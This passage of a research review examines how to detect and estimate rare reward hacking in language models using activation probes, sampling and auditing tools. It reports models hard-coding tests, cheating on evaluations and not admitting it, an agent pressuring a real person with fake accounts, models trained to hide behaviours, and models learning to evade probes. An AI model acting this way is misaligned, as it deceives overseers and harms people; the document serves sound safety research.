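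Text generation also resembles running a recurrent network, a case that ARC has not solved. A language model uses the same weights for every token and feeds each token back in as input. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs because reusing weights allows far more complicated structure to arise. Depth adds to the difficulty. Cumulant propagation already fell behind sampling at 32 layers and a width of 256, and a 1,000-token rollout from a 30-layer model involves 30,000 layer computations, many of which depend on earlier ones.

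## What do activation probes for reward hacking detect, and can they measure a rate?

Probes use a network's internals much more simply than the methods ARC hopes to build. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations during a rollout and scores the rollout. A high score means the activations resemble those from rollouts that a judge labelled as hacks. The best probes now detect shortcuts in code with few mistakes and almost no extra computation. Measuring a small hack rate with a probe is much harder, because a probe can only score rollouts the model has already produced, and false alarms outnumber hacks when hacks are rare.

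To train a probe, researchers collect labelled rollouts and record the activations at each token. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, these are 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The simplest probe multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the weights and b until hacks tend to score high and honest rollouts low. Since a rollout has many tokens, the probe needs a rule for combining their scores, such as taking the average or the highest few. The researchers then choose a threshold, and the probe flags every rollout that scores above it.

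Many probes convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability but depends on how common hacks were in the training data. Suppose a well-calibrated probe, trained on equal numbers of hacks and honest rollouts, gives a rollout 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that it is a hack. If only one rollout in 100,000 is a hack, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. This adjustment requires knowing the hack rate, so averaging the probe's outputs does not give that rate.

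### Recognising shortcuts in code

Jiang and colleagues trained and tested probes on 173,561 rollouts of Qwen3-8B, in which the model wrote code, saw the test results and could revise its work twice. It could also edit the tests in some rollouts but not in others. They prompted the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and, when the tests were read-only, added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The model took a shortcut in about a fifth of the rollouts. The main results therefore describe hacking that was common and openly allowed.

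The best activation-only probe reads two layers at every token of the model's final turn and averages the eight highest token scores. The team trained it on 375 problems and tested it on 315 others. They calculated the AUC for each problem separately and averaged the results, so a detector could not score well just by recognising which problems make shortcuts likely. The table also gives the share of shortcuts each detector caught at two false-positive rates (the share of honest rollouts it flagged).

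| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics of the final files | 0.953 | 83% | 71% |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 75% | 44% |
| Best activation-only probe | 0.987 | 92% | 79% |
| Probe on an added question about honesty | 0.993 | 91% | 86% |
| Activation probes plus file features | 0.997 | 99% | 92% |

The 22 file features include how many test cases the model removed and how many expected outputs appear word for word in its code. Their AUC differs from the activation-only probe's by 0.002, well within the margin of error. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though, the probe caught 79% of shortcuts and the file features only 44%. This comparison matters more for rare hacks because even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The probe's advantage seems to come from the read-only problems, since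 the file features caught slightly more at that threshold where the model could edit the tests (45% against 41%).

Some of what the probe detects also appears in the text. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment, so a probe could do well by detecting the model's description of its code. But comments can't fully explain the detection. When the team trained a model with a penalty from the word-statistics detector, the model learned to omit such comments, and the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation probe not used in that training flagged 96% of them.

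What a probe detects also depends on what its labels count as a hack. Jiang and colleagues labelled attempted shortcuts separately from successful exploits, which pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. They trained probes with only the successes labelled as hacks, so failed attempts counted as honest. With editable tests, the same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.968 for successes but only 0.650 for attempts. A simpler activation probe scored 0.303 on attempts, so it usually ranked them below honest rollouts.

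The first version of the labels skipped rollouts with very short solutions and mistakenly treated them as honest. In thousands of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without offering a solution. The simpler probe, trained on those labels, tended to rank such rollouts below honest failures, with an AUC of 0.16, while the best activation-only probe had an AUC of 0.80. A probe that does well on known exploits may therefore miss one that nobody has labelled.

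The probe can also score a rollout before the model has finished it. Its AUC was 0.79 a tenth of the way through the final turn, 0.92 halfway through and 0.98 nine-tenths of the way through. On read-only problems, the AUC at the one-tenth point was only 0.62. On average, the model had already produced half of its text for the whole rollout by the time it was a tenth of the way through the final turn. Some of those partial rollouts presumably contained a shortcut already, so the figures don't show how far in advance a probe can predict one.

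Using the probes to apply a large penalty during reinforcement learning reduced the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests from 82–91% to 1–5%. The share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. A weak penalty barely helped, because a detected shortcut could still receive more reward than an honest failure. In general, training a model against a probe can make the probe less effective, since the model may learn to hack in ways that score low on the probe.

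### A hacking model and a hacking rollout

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled their probe's training data by model instead of by rollout. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B. The control version learned from ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack version from School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of answers that exploit how they will be graded. They then trained the probe to tell the two versions' activations apart, labelling every token from the hack version as hacking, even in an honest answer.

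The monitor first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. The monitor then compresses these features, applies a linear classifier to each token, and averages the results over the tokens and the last four layers. It flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The team tested the monitor on model versions it had not been trained on, which were fine-tuned with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hack data. The average score rose with the share of hack data, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama, but Qwen's levelled off. The team also compared the flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers using F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of hacks flagged) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixed versions, between 0.78 and 0.96 on the hack versions and 1.00 on the controls.

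These figures are hard to use for estimating a hack rate, because F1 depends on how common hacking is. If 90% of answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95. F1 also doesn't show the false-positive rate, which matters most when hacks are rare. The rise in the average score doesn't measure the hack rate either, since a model trained on 5% hack data doesn't necessarily hack 5% of the time. The monitor may partly be detecting other traces of the fine-tuning, such as style.

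Wilhelm and colleagues report that the signal often appears early in a rollout, before the finished answer that an outside judge would read. In Llama the score was highest near the start of the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. The result does not show whether a probe can warn of hacking during training, before a model starts to hack, because the researchers had already trained these models to do it.

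A follow-up, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026), tested fine-tuned models in a text game about household tasks, with added cheats such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Among the Qwen versions, the one trained only on hacks had the highest average activation score, but the version whose training data was half hacks used the cheats most, with an exploit rate of 45%. The average score therefore did not correctly rank these models by how often they hacked.

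Activations were more useful for predicting the next step. A classifier using only activations predicted whether the model's next action would be an exploit with an AUC of 0.77, and the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk preceded 68% of the exploits. These results are based on 184 exploits. For bad actions of any kind, the AUC was only 0.57, rising to 0.67 when the researchers added the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation. A model inclined to hack can exploit a grader only when the environment offers a way to do it.

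### From flagged rollouts to a rate

For estimation, a probe is a cheap judge that makes mistakes. As with any such judge, the share of rollouts it flags is s × p + f × (1 − p), where s is the share of hacks it catches and f the share of honest rollouts it wrongly flags. Solving for the hack rate p gives

p = (flag rate − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives the right answer on average if s and f are correct for the rollouts in question.

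The 4,000 rollouts that Jiang and colleagues collected under a neutral prompt, 37 of which cheated, show how well this might work. The team applied the best activation-only probe unchanged, with a threshold that had flagged 1% of honest rollouts in the main test set. It caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the 3,963 honest rollouts. That is about 27 correct flags and 4 false ones, or a flag rate of 0.78%. The correction then gives

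(0.0078 − 0.001)/(0.73 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0093,

which matches the counted 0.93%. But this check is circular, because the 73% and 0.1% come from the same 4,000 rollouts, after the judge had labelled every one. A tester who needed the probe would have to take s and f from elsewhere.

The obvious source is the main test set, where the probe caught 92% of shortcuts at the same 1% false-positive rate. The table applies those figures to the neutral read-only pool and to a second pool where the model could edit the tests and the prompt no longer said "by any means necessary".

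| | Read-only tests | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rate counted by the judge | 0.93% | 19.5% |
| Share of shortcuts flagged | 73% | 82% |
| Share of honest rollouts flagged | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Overall flag rate | 0.78% | 18.4% |
| Rate corrected with the main test set's figures | −0.25% | 19.1% |

The correction works well for the common behaviour, helped by errors in s and f that partly cancel. For the rarer behaviour it gives a negative rate, because the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the total flag rate. The actual false-positive rate at one threshold differed about thirtyfold between the two pools. The probe still separated hacks from honest rollouts in both pools, with a pooled AUC above 0.98, but its scores for honest rollouts shifted enough to make an estimate of a low rate unreliable.

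At lower rates, even the right figures do not help much. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵, a million rollouts contain about ten hacks. A probe that performs exactly as it did on the read-only pool would flag 7.3 of them, along with about 1,000 honest rollouts, or about 137 false flags for every true one. Random variation in the false flags again exceeds the number of true ones, so an estimate with 10% relative error would take almost two billion rollouts and require the tester to know f to within about 7 in 10 million.

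A stricter threshold lowers f, but the tester still has to show how low it is. With the threshold that gave 0.1% false positives on the main test set, the probe flagged at most one of the 3,963 honest rollouts and caught 46% of the shortcuts. Even if it flagged none, the bound for zero hits allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.076%, which is 76 times a hack rate of 10⁻⁵. The recall figures are also uncertain, because 27 catches out of 37 are compatible with a true recall of about 56% to 86%, and all 37 shortcuts came from ten problems.

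### What screening saves

A more careful judge can review everything the probe flags, as with any error-prone first judge. In the example above, that judge would read about 1,000 rollouts instead of a million.

Screening does not reduce the number of rollouts the model has to generate, since the probe can only flag hacks in rollouts that have already been generated. It increases the number when the probe misses some hacks. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, finding 100 hacks takes about ten million rollouts if the judge reads everything, and 13.7 million if the probe passes only 73% of the hacks to the judge. Running the probe takes very little time. Jiang and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds to score a turn, compared with 25 milliseconds to generate a single token.

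Stopping unpromising rollouts early would not save much generation in this setting. Halfway through the final turn, the model had already produced 73% of its text on average, so stopping every rollout there would save at most about 27%. Early stopping would also discard any hacks that had not yet shown up in the score.

The rollouts that the probe passes need a check of their own. The tester can have the judge read a random sample of them and combine the two groups:

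p = flag rate × (share of flagged rollouts that are hacks) + (1 − flag rate) × (share of unflagged rollouts that are hacks).

In the neutral read-only pool, the probe missed ten hacks among 3,969 unflagged rollouts. A random check of 400 of those rollouts would have missed all ten hacks about one time in three. In that case, the tester would have estimated a rate of 0.68% instead of 0.93%.

The check is much less informative at a rate of 10⁻⁵. About 2.7 hacks would remain among the 999,000 unflagged rollouts, and a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. That clean sample would show only that missed hacks are rarer than about 0.03%, which is 30 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 checks, as many as a judge would need without the probe. Screening therefore reduces the checking needed to show that hacking is rare only if the tester trusts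 the probe's recall, and recall measured on known exploits may be wrong for unknown ones. Checking high-scoring unflagged rollouts more often, and reweighting accordingly, would help if missed hacks tend to score above average, but hacks that use a new kind of exploit might not.

Filtering by the visible tests has a similar gap. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, found hacks among solutions that failed the visible tests, often because the model first hard-coded some answers and then tried to write a real solution. Discarding every failed solution would leave these attempts out of the count. The filter is safe if only rewarded hacks matter and the grader gives no partial credit.

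### Ranking prompts before drawing rollouts

Activations could reduce the number of rollouts a tester needs by showing where to sample. The tester could run the model on each prompt without generating anything, use the activations to group prompts by how likely they are to produce hacks, and sample more rollouts from the likelier groups. The estimate of the average rate remains unbiased if every group gets some rollouts and the tester weights each group by its size.

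As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of this for reward hacking. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested something similar for harmful requests, without activations. Qwen 2.5 7B answered each of 5,694 prompts five times and gave no harmful answer to 4,923 of them. A classifier trained on the five-answer results for other prompts ranked these 4,923 using their wording and embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). With 150 answers per prompt, 790 of the 4,923 produced at least one harmful answer. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of those 790, which is 2.54 times as many as random selection would find. For Gemma 3n E4B, the factor was 1.87.

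Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. Sorting prompts by similarity to ones that had already failed gave factors of 2.40 and 1.68. Some of the failures may be judging errors, since the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 150 draws per prompt it would report a failure on 14% of perfectly safe prompts. The observed share for Qwen was 16%.

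A ranking of this quality helps more with finding a hack than with estimating a rate. Suppose the top tenth of prompts produced 25.4% of all hacks. Sampling only those prompts would find the first hack about 2.5 times as fast. Estimating the average rate also requires rollouts on the other nine-tenths, which produce about three-quarters of the hacks. The most efficient plan gives each group rollouts in proportion to its size times the square root of its hack rate. Here that would reduce the number of rollouts needed for a given precision by only about 4%.

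A nearly perfect ranking would save far more samples. All 37 shortcuts under the neutral read-only prompt came from ten of the 125 problems. Someone who knew in advance which ten they were, and that the others were safe, could have sampled only those ten and cut the number of samples by a factor of 12.5.

Activations recorded before a model answers contain information about how it will perform. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a coding task would be correct, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used such activations to predict how often a model would solve each competition maths problem in a set. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the rank correlation between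 predicted and measured success rates was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for predictions from word statistics of the question.

These probes predict success, which is common, and they become less accurate when a model reasons for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, possibly because more of the outcome then depends on what the model happens to write after the prompt. Predicting failure could still help locate hacks, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploits become dominant only on hard problems. But a problem's difficulty doesn't reveal whether its grader is flawed, and a probe can't detect a flaw from the prompt if nothing there hints at it.

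Training runs can also reveal risky prompts. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few earlier runs how the outcomes on one prompt change the model's behaviour on others, and it can identify the prompts that contribute most to later hacking. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking would reach half of a 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts, with a typical error of 11.3%. It uses only counts of behaviour, not activations. It needs earlier runs with the same loophole, and it predicts when hacking will become widespread rather than measuring how rare it is at the start.

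### Branching from promising beginnings

Activations can also guide sampling during a rollout. GA-AMLS, the sampler in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, multiplies the fractions of activations kept at each of several levels. Multilevel splitting, the general method behind GA-AMLS, also works on text. It pauses unfinished rollouts, copies those that look likely to end in the rare event, and continues each copy with fresh random draws.

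A level could be a probe score above some cut-off at a given point in the rollout. Suppose that a tester starts 1,000 rollouts and pauses them a quarter of the way through, when 20 are above the first cut-off. The tester makes 50 copies of each and continues to the halfway point, where 50 of the 1,000 copies are above the second cut-off. Each of those gets 20 copies, and 100 of the resulting 1,000 rollouts end in a hack. The estimate is

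0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

The model has generated as much text as in 1,000 full rollouts, which would contain 0.1 hacks on average under plain sampling. The 100 hacks share at most 20 beginnings, so they provide less information than 100 independent hacks would.

This version misses every hack whose beginning falls below the cut-offs. If one in 1,000 of the discarded rollouts would have ended in a hack, the true rate is about ten times the estimate. Liu and colleagues' sampler avoids this bias by keeping some rollouts in every group and adjusting their weights.

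Branching, like prefilling, helps only if some beginnings are much more likely than others to end in a hack, and EleutherAI's accidental hacks give reason to doubt this. The score must also predict the hack before it happens. If a partial rollout scores high because it already contains the exploit, copying it produces more examples of a hack the sampler has already found.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest test so far. Their sampler used activations without a trained probe. Early in each text, it clustered unfinished texts with similar activations, and later it grouped them by the judge's score for the text so far. In one task, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story about a mysterious cabinet, and about one in 80,000 continuations was toxic. Each run was limited to 14,336 samples, and the team did 40 runs with each way of grouping. A gain of 2 in the table means the method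 needs half as many samples as plain sampling.

| How the sampler grouped unfinished stories | Gain over plain sampling | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| By the judge's score throughout | 0.38 | 6% |
| By the last token's activations in layer 3, then by score | 1.01 | 9% |
| By the last token's activations in layer 3 and the final layer, then by score | 2.02 | 6% |
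| By average activations in layer 4, then by score | 2.16 | 3% |

Plain sampling with the same budget would estimate zero about 84% of the time, so even the judge's score made toxic stories much easier to find. But using the score gave a worse estimate than plain sampling because the weights varied so much. Clustering by activations partly fixed this. The best choice halved the number of samples needed, but this gain depended on the layer and was modest for an event this rare. A single run was still typically off by more than the rate itself. The reference rate came from about 13 toxic stories in roughly a million and is uncertain by 28%, so the reported errors of 1% to 4% in the averages of the activation-guided runs aren't reliable.

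On jailbreak requests to Llama-3.1-8B, grouping by activations first was also more accurate than using the judge's score alone. In three categories, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26% with activation grouping and by 32% to 61% with the judge's score alone. The test shows that activations can improve the grouping, but not that branching is needed at these rates, because plain sampling can easily measure behaviour this common.

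Nobody seems to have published a test of branching on reward hacking, with or without a probe. A probe trained on hacks might group partial rollouts better than unlabelled clusters do. Like the steering vectors used to build proposals, it would affect only the efficiency of an unbiased sampler. Training it would require labelled hacks, and it might distribute copies poorly for exploits absent from its training data. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, grouping partial texts with a separate text encoder, which would not need the model's activations. Their results therefore don't show whether the gain required those activations or only a better summary of the text so far.

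## What could internals reveal that better sampling could not?

Unlimited sampling would reveal everything about the hack rate itself. Suppose the model and the prompt x stay fixed, and the judge decides from the text of the rollout alone. The hack rate is then

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of rollout y, and h(y) is again 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. The activations do not appear in this sum. Two networks that give every rollout the same probability have the same hack rate, however much their activations differ, and enough plain sampling would measure that rate to any precision. Internals can make the measurement cheaper, but they can't change what it converges to.

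Using less compute can still make an otherwise infeasible estimate possible. In ARC's example of three independent conditions, knowing the structure reduces the number of trials needed from about 10¹⁸ to a few million. Because this advantage is in compute, a fair test would compare internal signals and sampling at the same compute budget.

The argument assumes that the tester only wants to know how often hacks occur, that the judge recognises them, that the tester has the right prompts and that the model will not change. If any of these assumptions is false, even a perfect estimate of p(x) may not measure what the tester needs to know.

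### Was the hack deliberate?

On EleutherAI's problems, a model may add the comment BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK to skip the tests, or because it mistook a hint for part of the specification. The text is identical in both cases, and the judge counts both as hacks. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because a clearer problem description would probably prevent the accidental hack, but a model that looks for flaws may find another flaw to exploit.

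Researchers usually judge whether a hack was deliberate from the model's written reasoning. EleutherAI, for example, found few traces containing words such as "exploit" and concluded that early hacks were mostly accidental. This kind of inference is becoming less reliable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from five leading models, each given 475 test runs on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but an investigator who relied on their reasoning or their answers would have missed much of the cheating.

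Models are also solving harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model's misbehaviour and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

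Noticing that a grader passes in the expected answer probably takes much less thought than that. A trace that never mentions the flaw is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't notice it. However, the mathematics results measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and it is unknown how often models plan exploits this way. Very long plans may still need text, because a transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers.

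Sampling can also be used to study causes, by changing the situation and sampling again. AISI did this after agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often justified the attack by concluding that the target was simulated, but the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks, so that belief probably did not drive the behaviour.

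The same design would suit reward hacking. A tester could tell the model that the developers have fixed the grader's flaw. Deliberate exploits should then become rarer, while accidental ones should continue at about the old rate. The tester would have to word this carefully, since mentioning a flaw also draws attention to it. At the first rate EleutherAI counted, about 3 in 10,000, the tester would need about 150,000 rollouts with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half.

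A simpler approach is to infer intent from the output. Deng and colleagues do this by also counting correct solutions that come with a rigged run_tests() function. They treat the function as rigged if it accepts a placeholder that returns 0, rejects the reference solution or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The last condition may also catch a model that wrote weak tests out of carelessness.

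Activations could in principle show what a model knows but does not write. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using models fine-tuned to use a secret while denying they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered every question as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret.

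One of their tools was the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into next-token predictions. When the gender model refused to state the gender, the lens could still produce words for the right one. On ordinary questions, these readings raised the auditor's success in most settings. Readings from the original models, before fine-tuning, did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the activations contained knowledge that fine-tuning had added and the model would not state.

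Sampling with prefills worked better, however. The team asked for the secret directly and started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". With this kind of attack, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. All the methods did poorly on the secret word in this test, though prefills did better when the team asked for the word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not represent the secret. Activations should be more informative about reward hacking, because any knowledge of the flaw that contributes to an exploit has to be present while the model writes the exploit.

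Finding such knowledge would still not show that it caused the hack. A model that writes code for run_tests() will represent tests and graders in its activations whether or not it goes on to exploit them. To establish a cause, a tester has to intervene, for example by removing a direction from the activations and then sampling to check whether hacking falls while honest performance stays the same.

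A direction found with one kind of exploit may also fail on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In one model family, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more often.

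The strongest argument for using internals as well as sampling is that they might separate deliberate reward hacks from accidental ones. No published experiment seems to have tested this by using activations to separate the two and then changing the prompts to check the result.

### Hacks that the judge does not recognise

If a judge never flags a certain exploit, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of a rate that excludes that exploit. Such misses may become more common as models improve. *CoT Monitoring* reported in 2025 that agents discovered more complex, harder-to-detect hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. AISI revised the monitor behind its July results several times and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, but still describes its counts as lower bounds.

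A probe trained on the judge's labels can learn to miss the same hacks the judge misses, as Jiang and colleagues found when rollouts that gutted the test file had been wrongly labelled honest. An activation tool can find a hack that nobody has labelled only if it can identify a behaviour that nobody specified in advance.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a task of this kind. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using a stronger method for some than for others. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.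 The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefills, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three sampling tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

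The five tools that used internals were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, "activation oracles" (language models that describe another model's activations in words) and two kinds of steering. These tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, they did worse on average than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

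These results favour sampling, but the comparison did not give the methods equal computation. The tools' output did not count towards the 25,000-token limit, so the sampling tools could use a second model and many extra answers without using up any of it. The logit lens, the autoencoders and the oracles used activations from only 50 generic prompts. None of the 13 set-ups applied an activation tool to the helper's varied inputs. Since the sampling tools gained nothing without the helper either, the main advantage may have come from the variety of inputs.

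One of the 14 behaviours was a form of reward hacking, in which the model hard-coded test cases for impossible problems and presented the result as a complete solution. The autoencoders surfaced a useful clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and typically missed the behaviour. The autoencoders did help with a behaviour involving scepticism about AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. Activation oracles reached 14, and prefills and text completion with a helper each reached 15. A stronger investigator might make better use of these clues.

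These results fit the personal view of Taylor, who helped write the AISI report, that auditors can usually find a hidden goal with either activation tools or prefills if the model is aware of the goal. An accidental hack is different because the model may not know of any exploit for either method to reveal.

For such hacks, the best alternative to an activation tool is a better judge. EleutherAI's secure graders, for example, can expose an exploit that nobody has seen before, but building one may be impossible for open-ended research or writing. Where a secure grader can be built, a tester could also use it to test activation tools directly, by hiding its verdicts, letting the tool flag suspicious rollouts and checking whether the tool finds hacks that the ordinary judge passed. Nobody seems to have run such a test on an exploit type that was absent from the tool's training data.

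### Inputs that nobody samples

No amount of sampling on a fixed set of prompts gives direct evidence about other prompts. A model might exploit graders only in one company's code or, as in Hilton's example of misbehaviour, only once it concludes that a certain year has arrived. A developer usually has the prompts for a training run, so this problem mostly arises when the model is used after training.

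Activation tools have a similar limitation, because a model produces activations only for the inputs it is run on. If a hack depends on a condition that never occurs in those inputs, the activations may show no sign of it.

AuditBench includes a behaviour of this type. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the five tools that used internals helped. The investigator had more success by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper to vary the starting point. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. With the weaker training against confession, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model that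 had learned from documents and 14 of 16 on the one that had learned from conversations.

The target model in effect served as a proposal distribution for inputs, and this form of sampling found a condition that the activation tools had missed. It may have worked because the team had taught the behaviour with text that mentioned the condition. In the version trained on conversations, the training objective covered only the assistant's messages, so the model was not trained to generate user messages that mentioned the condition, but it still processed them as input. A condition that arose through reinforcement learning might not appear as readily in the user messages a model generates.

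The weights, unlike the activations, must contain whatever makes the model respond to a rare condition. A method that analysed the weights could therefore detect a trigger that no tested input contains, which is part of ARC's goal. No such method yet works on a trained language model of realistic size. For reward hacking, researchers could start by planting an exploit that depends on an unusual phrase, leaving the phrase out of all the test prompts, and comparing an activation tool, a weight-based tool and a search over inputs with the same computing budget.

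### The model after more training

A developer about to start reinforcement learning often cares more about the hack rate a thousand steps later than about the present rate. The later rate depends on the training as well as the present model, and two models with the same rate now can respond differently to the same training.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose an update of small size η makes an exploit y on problem A more likely. The logarithm of the hack rate p on problem B then changes by about

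η × ∇log p · ∇log P(y).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the dot product is large when raising one probability also raises the other. Two models can have the same p and P(y) but different gradients. Suppose both hack on problem B at a rate of 10⁻⁵, but each update on problem A raises log p by 2 in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second. If the effect stays the same, after five updates the first model hacks on problem B in about 20% of rollouts, while the second still hacks at a rate of 10⁻⁵. No amount of sampling from the original models on problem B would have distinguished them.

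*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports an experiment with this pattern, using three pairs of behaviours. A first stage of fine-tuning left both behaviours in each pair at or near zero. A second stage then taught the model one of the two, using 1,000 examples. Both behaviours increased in models that had been through the first stage, but only the taught behaviour increased in models that had skipped it. The other behaviour was close to zero in both sets of models before the second stage, so measuring its rate then would not have shown which models would later develop it.

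Several activation methods try to predict such changes. One of the best known, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can apply them to training data by measuring how far an example's activations differ from the model's own along a persona vector. A large difference means the example is likely to strengthen the trait. The method can catch examples that filters based on language models miss.

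Li and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers afterward. They averaged the activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the original models' answers was only −0.07, so the prompts closer to the training data were not just those that already drew harmful answers.

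The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores within each group, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the effect. A separate text encoder might give similar distances without access to the model, but they did not test this in their main analysis.

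*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that a change learned on training prompts should carry over to a test prompt in proportion to the overlap between the activations they produce. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured a related quantity before fine-tuning and found a correlation of about 0.79 with the shifts that fine-tuning later caused. But the measurement for one dataset predicted the effects of fine-tuning on another nearly as well. It mostly measured how easily fine-tuning could change the model's answers to a prompt, rather than anything specific to harmful intent.

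Predicting the size of a change is harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages a model's activations over the training data, then adds those averages to the model's activations as it answers, before any fine-tuning. On one task with Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that a hidden preference would appear in 23% of answers, and after fine-tuning it appeared in 63%. Filters based on keywords or meaning predicted 0%. On two smaller models, the forecast took about a tenth to a quarter of the GPU time of fine-tuning. The method predicted the right direction in these tests, but it underestimated the rate on the Qwen2.5-32B task by nearly a factor of three.

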